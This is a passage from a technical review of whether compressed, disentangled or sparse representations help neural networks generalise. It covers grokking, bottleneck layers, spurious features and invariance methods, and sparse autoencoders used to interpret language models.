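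The high correlation of prequential regret is less surprising because each block is new to the network when it predicts the labels, so the measure resembles a series of small tests on unseen data. The proof that the regret limits the description length of the weights also needs a condition that can fail when a network memorises strongly and does fail when a network underfits. On a harder set of photographs with 100 categories, three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, though the correlation across all 99 networks was still about 0.9.

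### Grokking as a test

Some small networks reach zero training error long before they do any better than chance on new examples. Much later, their test accuracy jumps. This is called grokking, and researchers often study it with clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Grokking is useful for testing explanations of generalisation because the network fits its training data perfectly both before and after the jump, so a better fit can't explain the improvement.

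*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracks the complexity of networks through this transition. In theory, a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this in general, but compressing the network into a smaller file gives an upper limit, because the file and the program that unpacks it together reproduce the network's behaviour. The compression is lossy, meaning it discards some detail in the weights.

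The networks' compressed size rose while they memorised their training examples and fell when they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, also grew more complex as they memorised, but they never became simpler or generalised.

The rise and fall alone is only correlational evidence. Removing the regularisation is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence, but regularisation changes more than the compressed size. It might make the network generalise in some other way and simplify it as a side effect. To show that simplicity causes generalisation, an experiment would have to change the complexity while keeping the other effects of regularisation fixed.

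We cannot use grokking to separate compression of the weights from compression of the activations either. Adilova and colleagues cite work on networks with added noise in which clustering each class around a single point leads to both grokking and a loss of information about the input.

### Activations, weights or function

Compressing the activations is not necessary for generalisation. Adilova and colleagues note that reversible networks, which discard nothing, can do little to cluster each class tightly, yet they generalise as well as the best conventional networks. Compression is not sufficient either, as the encoder with the stored list of labels shows. It can still contribute to a guarantee of generalisation, provided the encoder has not memorised its training set.

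The evidence for compressing the weights is better, but the weights matter only through the function they compute. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can change how many bits the weights take to write down without changing a single prediction. A short description of the weights is therefore best understood as proof that the function has a short description. Of the three kinds of compression, compressing the function has the strongest link to generalisation, though most of the experimental evidence is correlational. A short description guarantees a limit on the gap between training and test error, but a network with a long description may still do well.

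The number of units in a layer is a poor guide to this kind of simplicity. A fully connected layer of 200 units with 100 inputs has 20,000 weights. A bias towards low rank might give their matrix rank 3, and then 3 × (100 + 200) = 900 numbers would be enough to specify them. The autoencoder that numbered its training images had only one code unit, but its decoder was as large as the training set.

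## Whether compressed features hold up under new conditions

The guarantees for compressed networks assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a bottleneck layer on examples from other sources. They simulated six systems, each described by three numbers that change over time. To hide these numbers, they placed each system's three-dimensional space at a random angle inside a ten-dimensional one and added noise. This gave ten noisy measurements, and the network had to predict the next value of each.

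The model trained on three of the systems at many random rotation angles. The tests used new angles and the three systems left out of training.

Most of the network was a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random weights. A trained bottleneck layer compressed the reservoir's activations into a code, and a linear readout turned that code into ten predictions. This network worked on new rotations and on the unseen systems. Without the bottleneck layer, it fitted the training data but failed both tests. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this kind of generalisation.

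### What else changed when the layer was removed

Rajpal and Goodman do not describe the version without a bottleneck in detail, but the reservoir in their design is fixed, so removing the bottleneck layer leaves only the readout to train. That version therefore had no trained hidden layer of any width. It may have failed because it could not learn a representation at all, rather than because it lacked a narrow one.

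The results for different widths support this reading. Prediction error fell as the layer grew to ten units, which matched the number of measurements, and rose only slightly in wider layers. If narrowness were what reduced the error, we would expect the best width to be closer to three and much wider layers to do as badly as having no such layer.

The layer and the readout are both linear, so together they amount to a single matrix with 500 columns and ten rows, one row per prediction. A layer of ten units can produce any such matrix, because each unit can compute one prediction and the readout can pass it on. A ten-unit layer can therefore compute the same functions as a direct readout, so its advantage must come from how the weights were found. Rajpal and Goodman trained the bottleneck by gradient descent on many rotations, but fitted the readout by ridge regression, which is linear regression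 with a penalty on large weights. A fairer comparison would train a direct readout by gradient descent on the same data.

Layers with fewer than ten units rule out some solutions, which is harmful in this task. With a fixed readout, three units can only produce predictions within one three-dimensional subspace, but each rotation moves the system into a different one. On average, a fixed three-dimensional subspace captures only 30% of the variance of a system randomly rotated in ten dimensions.

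The code's effective dimension stayed near three even when the layer had ten units. This fits the view that wide layers can learn low-dimensional structure without being forced to, but the data also made this result likely, since a code that follows a three-dimensional system needs only about three directions.

The success on unseen systems is still a real result. Rajpal and Goodman tuned the reservoir's settings on new rotations of the training systems, which makes the test on rotations easier, but the error on unseen systems was about the same. They also found that networks generalised better when the code's three main directions predicted their own future well. This is only a correlation, and they leave open whether a network could generalise without such a code.

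### Squares on the right

A code with a separate unit for each factor should help a network handle new combinations of factors. For example, a network that has learned "square" and "on the right" separately should be able to draw a square on the right. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) with VAEs, β-VAEs and a related method, using white figures that varied in shape, size, orientation and position.

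The easiest test split each of the five factors into three ranges, giving 243 combinations, and held out one of them: small ellipses in the bottom-right corner within a certain range of angles. All the networks could reconstruct these ellipses, whether or not their codes separated the factors.

The next test held out every square on the right-hand side, while training still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. None of the networks passed. Those with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The networks also failed when training included no shapes on the right, though Montero and colleagues accept that even a code with perfectly separate factors may not be enough to pass this test.

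Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that received the true factors directly, which gave it a perfectly disentangled code. It still could not generate the missing squares, so the encoders did not cause the failure.

Montero and colleagues then asked whether plain reconstruction does too little to make a network combine factors. In a new task, the network received two pictures and had to change the first to match the second in one respect, such as shape. It learned highly disentangled codes, but the results were similar. With a single combination held out, the loss was 37 in training and 14 on the new pictures. With a whole range of combinations held out, the loss rose from 50 in training to 346 on the new pictures. They conclude that the networks succeed when a new picture closely resembles the training pictures, and that disentangled codes help little.

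### How a decoder loses separate factors

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, looked for the cause in an even simpler task. A decoder received two coordinates, x and y, encoded by separate units, and had to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training data left out spots in a square region in the middle of the image but still included every value of x and every value of y.

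When the requested position lay in the region missing from the training data, the decoder drew several spots, some with only the right x and others with only the right y. It was adding up training images that matched either coordinate instead of finding the one position that matched both.

Liang and colleagues measured how separately each layer responded to the x and y coordinates and found that the separation declined from layer to layer. Training on the images alone does little to preserve this separation, because a decoder can fit them without processing x and y independently.

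They found two remedies. The first gives each value of x and each value of y its own map, as large as the image, and penalises maps of high rank or uneven strength. A vertical stripe, for example, has rank one because all its rows are the same. Without the penalties, the network had its lowest error on familiar positions and its highest in the missing region. Restricting the rank therefore helped under new conditions, but the restriction applied to maps in the decoder, not to the width of the code.

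The other remedy is to change the training data. Liang and colleagues added images of a single vertical stripe for each x and a single horizontal stripe for each y. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at positions it had never seen. When the training data also included some spots, it learned to draw a spot where the stripes meet. For images N pixels wide, the number of training images needed to reach 90% accuracy was proportional to N³ with spots alone and to N with stripes added.

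Liang and colleagues warn that a spot on a blank background is a toy problem. Later work has not settled whether compressed features hold up on richer data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the link between disentangled codes and generalisation to new combinations as an open debate, and notes that Montero and colleagues covered only some kinds of network. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) identifies the hard cases as those in which factors interact, so that one factor's effect on the picture depends on another.

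*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports a contrary result. Networks were trained on pictures in which an object's size was correlated with the viewing angle, then tested on pairs of size and angle that had never occurred in training. The encoder gave these pictures sensible codes, and the decoder could draw them. But the two code units that represented size and angle mixed them together, so this success did not depend on a disentangled code. Size and angle also vary smoothly, which may make it easier to fill gaps between familiar examples than it is with squares and ellipses.

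### Faster learning on familiar material

The best evidence for disentangled codes concerns the speed of learning. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from six candidates. In every row, one to three factors, such as the colour of the object, stay constant.

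"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" trained 360 encoders with several methods, then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each encoder's codes. For the first 20,000 training steps, networks that used more disentangled codes were more accurate, and disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. Given enough examples, the puzzle-solving networks could apparently untangle a mixed code themselves, but they could not recover information that the code had lost.

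Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the advantage lasted for about 640,000 puzzles. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable reduction in the number of examples needed for the simpler task of predicting single factors, perhaps because that task does not require comparing pictures. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the puzzle experiment with codes learned from paired pictures and again found a benefit only when there were few examples.

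The test puzzles were new, but the same program generated them from the same factor values as the training puzzles, so these tests did not involve new conditions. The studies therefore support the claim that disentangled codes speed up learning, which is compatible with the failures Montero and colleagues found.

### How compression can keep the wrong feature

In the cases so far, the code has contained the right factors. But a network that has to discard information may discard the feature that would have worked in new conditions. For example, an image classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels learned to use the background, since most of the cows stood on green pasture. A feature is called spurious if, like this one, it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

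*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) describes a small case in which compression favours the spurious feature. An object has two on-off properties, each present half the time. The label is 1 if exactly one of them is present, but noise sometimes flips it. For example, noise might flip 25% of labels, while the background might match the final label in 90% of training pictures.

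| What the code records | Bits | Correct in training | Correct if the background becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both properties of the object | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The background | 1 | 90% | 50% |

The background takes fewer bits and predicts the label better, so it scores better on the information bottleneck objective. A more compact code could use a single bit to record whether exactly one property is present, but that bit would still predict the training labels less accurately than the background does. The objective does not measure whether a feature will still predict the label under new conditions.

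A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect. Suppose a linear model receives two features, the object and the background, and has to predict the value of the object. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Without a penalty and with plenty of data, the model gives the object a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. Adding half the sum of the squared weights to the loss changes these to about 0.53 and 0.25, because using both correlated features keeps the weights small.

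*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analysed this effect for data with many dimensions. The penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on such data therefore leaves the model with some reliance on the background. The paper also showed that a network with random, fixed hidden weights behaves like a linear model with a penalty whose strength depends on how overparameterised the network is.

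### Larger networks and minority groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found cases where larger networks did worse on minority groups, even though they have room for both the right feature and the wrong one that simplicity can favour. One task was to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair, which went with being female in the training data. The other was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appeared in front of water. The minority groups were the exceptions to these patterns, such as blond men and waterbirds on land.

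Sagawa and colleagues gave the minority examples extra weight during training, so that each group counted equally. They then measured the error on the group where the model did worst. They also simulated data in which 90% of examples followed the spurious pattern.

| Data | Best small model | Overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
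| Simulated | 28.5% | about 55% |

The average error, by contrast, fell as the models got larger. The best small models could not fit all their training examples. Because the minority examples had extra weight, ignoring them would have added heavily to the training loss, so these models had to use features that worked for every group. The large models could rely on the background and memorise the exceptions.

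Sagawa and colleagues explain the choice between object and background by the number of examples a network has to memorise. Suppose there are 3,000 photographs, and the background gives the wrong answer only for the minority. The object gives the right answer for 80% of every group, because some photographs are unclear, so a network that uses the object must memorise the other 600. If the minority makes up 10% of the data, a network that uses the background has to memorise only 300. If that share rises to half, it has to memorise 1,500, more than if it used the object.

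The simulations followed this pattern, with overparameterisation doing more harm when the majority was larger or the spurious features were clearer than the object's own. When the groups were equal in size, the overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than any of the small ones. Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a linear model that can memorise examples through extra noise inputs. Under certain conditions, including a majority at least 2,000 times as large as the minority, the model's worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough of these inputs but can be below a quarter with none.

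This explanation also suggests fixing the problem by removing majority examples until the groups are the same size. For hair colour, that meant using only 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on this sample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all of them, and their average errors were almost the same. Giving minority examples extra weight doesn't have this effect in a model that can fit every example. When such a model is linear, training eventually reaches the same solution whatever the weights.

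The hair-colour experiment is some of the better evidence for narrow networks, because Sagawa and colleagues varied size by changing width. But they narrowed the whole network, whereas a network with a single narrow layer can still have plenty of room to memorise in its other layers. Narrowing also helped only when minority examples were given extra weight in training, which required knowing which examples those were. Without that weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

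The effects of other restrictions are also hard to predict. In overparameterised models, Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced worst-group error but raised average error, presumably because it made memorising harder. Bombari and Mondelli found that such a penalty increased reliance on a spurious feature, but their unpenalised model had enough data to avoid that feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a training method that improves both robustness and compressibility, so a compressible network need not be fragile.

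*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) splits worst-group error into a part that grows as a model aligns with spurious directions and a part that shrinks as it aligns with the directions that matter. Reducing the error therefore requires treating the two kinds of direction differently, and a bottleneck cannot do that just by limiting the number of directions.

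### Adding a constraint on invariance

One way to tell the two kinds of feature apart is to collect training data from several environments, such as photographs from different places. Invariant risk minimisation is a method for learning a code for which the same predictor is best in every environment. Suppose the background matches the label 90% of the time in one place and 80% in another. The best estimate of the label's probability given the background then differs between the two places, so the code should exclude the background. It can include the object's two properties, because they predict the label correctly 75% of the time in both places.

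Ahuja and colleagues showed that this constraint fails when the object determines the label completely. A classifier can then give some weight to the background and more to the object, and still classify every training example correctly in every environment. The constraint doesn't exclude this classifier, and in their example even an unlimited number of environments would not help. In a new environment with more extreme backgrounds, the weight on the background can cause errors.

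Compression helps in this case. If the object is a single on-off property and the background matches it 90% of the time, recording both takes about 1.47 bits. Recording the object alone takes 1 bit and is enough to determine the label, so an information penalty removes the background.

For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues proved that an information penalty gives the best possible accuracy in every new environment under these conditions:

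- The object's features contain everything the input reveals about the label. Random labelling errors are allowed if they are equally common everywhere.
- These features have a limited range, with a gap between the two classes.
- Every value they take in a new environment has already occurred somewhere in training. The background has no such restriction.
- In the training data, the background is a linear function of the object's features plus bounded, continuous noise with a mean of zero.

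The penalty works here with or without the invariance constraint, but the constraint alone does not. The third condition is essential because many boundaries fit in the gap between the classes, and if new objects fall inside it, no method can determine which boundary is right.

The situation is reversed when the background contains information about the label that the object lacks. In linear regression of this kind, the invariance constraint succeeds with or without the information penalty, but the penalty alone fails. The proof requires sufficiently varied training environments, and more than twice as many as the input has dimensions, so an input of ten measurements would need at least 21. Because people often do not know which situation they are in, Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both the constraint and the penalty.

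They tested the methods on image data, where the theory does not strictly apply because the networks are nonlinear. In the coloured digits, colour predicted the label in training but not in the test. In the animal photographs and the COCO pictures, the backgrounds could mislead a classifier. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Ordinary training | Information penalty | Invariance | Both |
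|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, exact labels | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Animal photographs | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO pictures | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on the digits match the theory well. On the other two sets, the information penalty did better alone than in combination, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute partly to imperfect tuning. The combination was also unreliable on a simple artificial task that it should solve according to the theory. It made no errors with three training environments but was wrong 43% of the time with six, compared with 2% for the information penalty alone.

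The penalty in these experiments did not require a narrow layer. For the coloured digits with exact labels, Ahuja and colleagues applied it to a layer of 256 units. They penalised the variance of the activations, which limits their entropy, and did not change the number of units.

Later work has mostly found further limits. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, note that invariance methods often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training. They trace this to penalties that work poorly when the environments are too similar or the network is overparameterised. Their method, which simulates additional differences between environments, did better than earlier versions in their tests.

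According to *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025), an information penalty helps only if the training environments are numerous and diverse enough. Otherwise, it may remove features that new environments require. *DivIL* (2025) describes a related problem with invariance training, which may keep only some of the stable features because those are enough for the training data. For example, if all the cows in the training photographs have horns, a classifier could ignore the rest of the animal and fail on a cow without horns.

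## Whether wide, sparse layers are easier to read than narrow ones

Sparse autoencoders limit the number of active code units instead of the total number. Researchers mostly use them to interpret a trained network, so the input is usually the activations of one of its layers.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a typical design. They run text through a language model and record a layer's activations, x, at each token. An encoder turns x into a code, c:

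c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Each row of M is a direction in the layer. The ReLU leaves a code unit at zero unless x points far enough along that unit's direction. The decoder multiplies each active unit by its direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x′:

x′ = Mᵀc

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the code:

|x − x′|² + α Σ|cᵢ|

A larger α leaves fewer units active. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions. Other designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active units. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

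### Why sparsity can fix the axes

Rotating the two-unit code for discs left the reconstruction and the sum of the squared activations unchanged, so neither could determine what each unit meant. Rotation does change the sum of the activations' absolute values.

Suppose a layer has two units. French text adds (0.6, 0.8) to their activations, and a mention of a dog adds (0.8, −0.6). The table compares a code whose units follow these two directions with one that copies the layer's activations. Both codes allow a perfect reconstruction of the activations. The totals in the table ignore minus signs.

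| Text | Code that follows the features | Total | Copied activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| Dog, not French | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 |
| French, with a dog | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.6 |

If each feature is present in 5% of texts, independently of the other, the average total is 0.10 for the code that follows the features and 0.14 for the copy, so the penalty is lower for the features' own directions. If every text were French and about a dog, the penalty would be lower for the copy. Sparsity can determine what the units mean only if the features are rare, which is an assumption about the data.

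Sparsity also makes a very wide code possible. With 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 units, infinitely many codes can reproduce the same activations, and the sparsity penalty selects one with little total activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a language model cannot be doing it. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful one might recover features that the language model cannot use.

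### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single block of layers, including a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders with codes of 512 to 131,072 units on eight billion samples of the layer's activations, and focused on a code of 4,096 units.

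Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one when judged only by the texts that activate it most strongly. He gave a higher score when a specific explanation fitted both the texts and the unit's effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it.

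This difference is large, though it comes from a single rater. An automated test showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When Bricken and colleagues held the feature at its maximum, the model wrote Arabic script after a list of numbers. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

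### Sparsity without width

Bricken and colleagues compared a wide, sparse code with the layer's own neurons. Cunningham and colleagues compared such a code with both the neurons and the principal components, which are the directions that a narrow linear layer would keep. They used GPT-4 to write a description of each feature from passages that activated it, then used GPT-3.5 to predict the feature's activation in other passages from that description. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and true activations.

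In the early layers of a small language model, the sparse features scored far higher than principal components, random directions or the layer's own units. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Individual scores varied even in an early layer, where the first five features listed scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained sparse codes with fewer units than the layer itself. The features in these codes scored about as well for interpretability as those in wider codes, but the narrow codes reconstructed the layer less accurately. So in this experiment sparsity made the features readable, and extra width let the codes capture more of the layer.

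An editing test also suggested that sparsity helps. Cunningham and colleagues changed a name in a sentence, then measured how many features they had to alter as the model processed the original sentence to make it respond as it did to the changed one. They needed to alter fewer sparse features than principal components. A code trained without the sparsity penalty had no advantage over principal components.

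### Twelve million live features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained codes of about 1, 4 and 34 million units on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to errors in code, sarcasm and deception. Many responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Changing a feature could change the model's output in the way the feature's description suggested. Shi and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues chose these examples from their successes and tuned the strength of each change by hand.

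Much of the extra width went unused. About 2% of the units in the smallest code were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest code, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live units.

### Near-random directions with good scores

The most serious challenge to these results concerns the tests used. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in language models. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

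They then trained sparse autoencoders with 73,728 code units on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained others whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The table gives summary scores for both kinds.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
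| Detecting a named concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these tests measured whether training had found the model's own features, the fully trained versions should have scored much higher than the others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when a code has tens of thousands of units, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

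People can also find meaning in random directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a unit or a random direction in a language model. They found one for 80% of units and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. A feature's being easy to name is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

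However, directions kept "close to random" could still change considerably. Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to gain an overlap of 0.6 with a new direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-unit layer typically overlap by about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Single units still detected concepts almost as well, so that test seems particularly poor at distinguishing learned directions from random ones.

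Other controls are more favourable to sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues trained one on a language model whose weights they had shuffled. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a network trained to predict chess moves, where the true state of the board is known. Features from the trained network reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for features from an untrained network. But simple classifiers trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, so the sparse features missed some of the network's information about the board.

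Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a judgement of the method. The results weaken the evidence from automated scores more than that from Jermyn's ratings or the Arabic feature, whose effect on the model's output was not part of the autoencoder's training.

### Features that split, merge and disappear

The number of units in the code affects which features appear. Bricken and colleagues' code of 512 units had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In their code of 4,096 units, this feature split into three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

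But features can also split when the data have no further structure. Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, generated points in two clusters, with the points in each scattered at random. A code with 1,000 random directions achieved a lower loss than the best code with two, because the extra directions helped to reproduce the scatter.

The penalty can also create gaps in a feature. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "the word *short*". An ideal code for *short* would activate both units, for a penalty of 2. If the *short* unit's direction combined both features' directions, that unit could reconstruct the same activations alone. With directions of length 1, the penalty would be √2, or about 1.4. The "starts with S" unit would then respond to other words that start with S but not to *short*, and someone who looked only at the words that activated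 it would not notice the gap.

Chanin and colleagues (2025) call this absorption, and Shi and colleagues report finding this same case in Gemma-2-2B. Across many sparse autoencoders, the average rate of absorption reached about 35% in a spelling test and rose with the width and sparsity of the code. Narrow codes have the opposite problem. If there are fewer units than features, training tends to merge features that often occur together. Changing the width may therefore replace one error with another.

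Features can also depend on the random seed. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their language model from different seeds, then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other copy was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same model, and 94% of the features in one had a fairly close match in the other. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that recurring features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others tend to respond to rare, superficial patterns.

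Leask and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in those directions, with about four active units per direction. Many features could therefore be combinations of simpler ones, though the experiment did not test whether the language model uses them as combinations.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

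Even if every feature in the code had a clear meaning, the features would not capture everything in the original layer. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their layer with the reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model lost 21% of the benefit the layer normally provides. With 131,072 features, it lost 5.5%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the features left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

Widening the code may not remove this error. Shi and colleagues give a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to a layer of Gemma 2 9B, where d is the number of code units:

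unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

By this formula, about 31% is unexplained with 16,384 units and 22% with a million. The unexplained share never falls below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation. This may be because part of the activity is dense, with no rare features for the penalty to favour.

The unexplained variance can also matter more than its size suggests. Marks and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to trace how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But the model stopped working properly when the researchers removed the reconstruction errors from the layers' running total, so the explanation also depended on these errors, which nobody had interpreted.

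### Simple probes and prompts

Many practical tasks start with a concept that someone has already named, and for these a simple probe (a small classifier trained on labelled activations) is hard to beat. Shi and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse features with ordinary probes when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. Probes on sparse features did worse on average in all four situations.

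Sparse features also did badly at steering. Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models write about given concepts while still following instructions fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Shifting the model's activations by their average difference between texts with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with a sparse feature scored 0.165.

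Part of the problem was choosing the right feature. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose it, steering with sparse features worked nearly as well as a standard method of retraining the model, though prompting still worked better. This makes sparse features look more useful for steering, but it requires labels, and one of the method's attractions is that it otherwise needs none.

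Sparse features do better when nobody can supply the right labels. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so nobody could tell from the data alone which cue was wrong. They traced the classifier's decisions to 67 sparse features in a small language model. A person read descriptions of what activated each feature and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after they retrained the classifier's last step. Switching off 55 random features had no effect.

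The leading teams have drawn different conclusions about sparse autoencoders. According to its title, as listed by Longterm Wiki, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported negative results on practical tasks and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic's interpretability team has continued to use them. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool", and the May 2026 issue describes work on using features' connections to later layers to predict which features will steer a model.

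### Building sparsity into the network

A sparse autoencoder gives a second, approximate description of a trained network. It would be simpler if the network's own units were readable. Bricken and colleagues first tried to achieve this by training language models with few active units, but it didn't work. They explain why using the example of a single unit that is either on or off.

Suppose a model has a single on/off unit to distinguish four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the unit is on in only one context, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Responding to two contexts therefore gives better predictions, even though the contexts never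 occur together.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. It is hard for a concept to be spread over many units when each unit has so few connections.

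They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, and another activated positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention layer used the first unit to find the mark and copied the second unit's value to the end of the text. Removing the circuit's few parts severely damaged the full model's performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

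Another circuit detected whether a list was inside another list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is much stronger evidence that an explanation of a circuit is right than the explanation merely sounding plausible.

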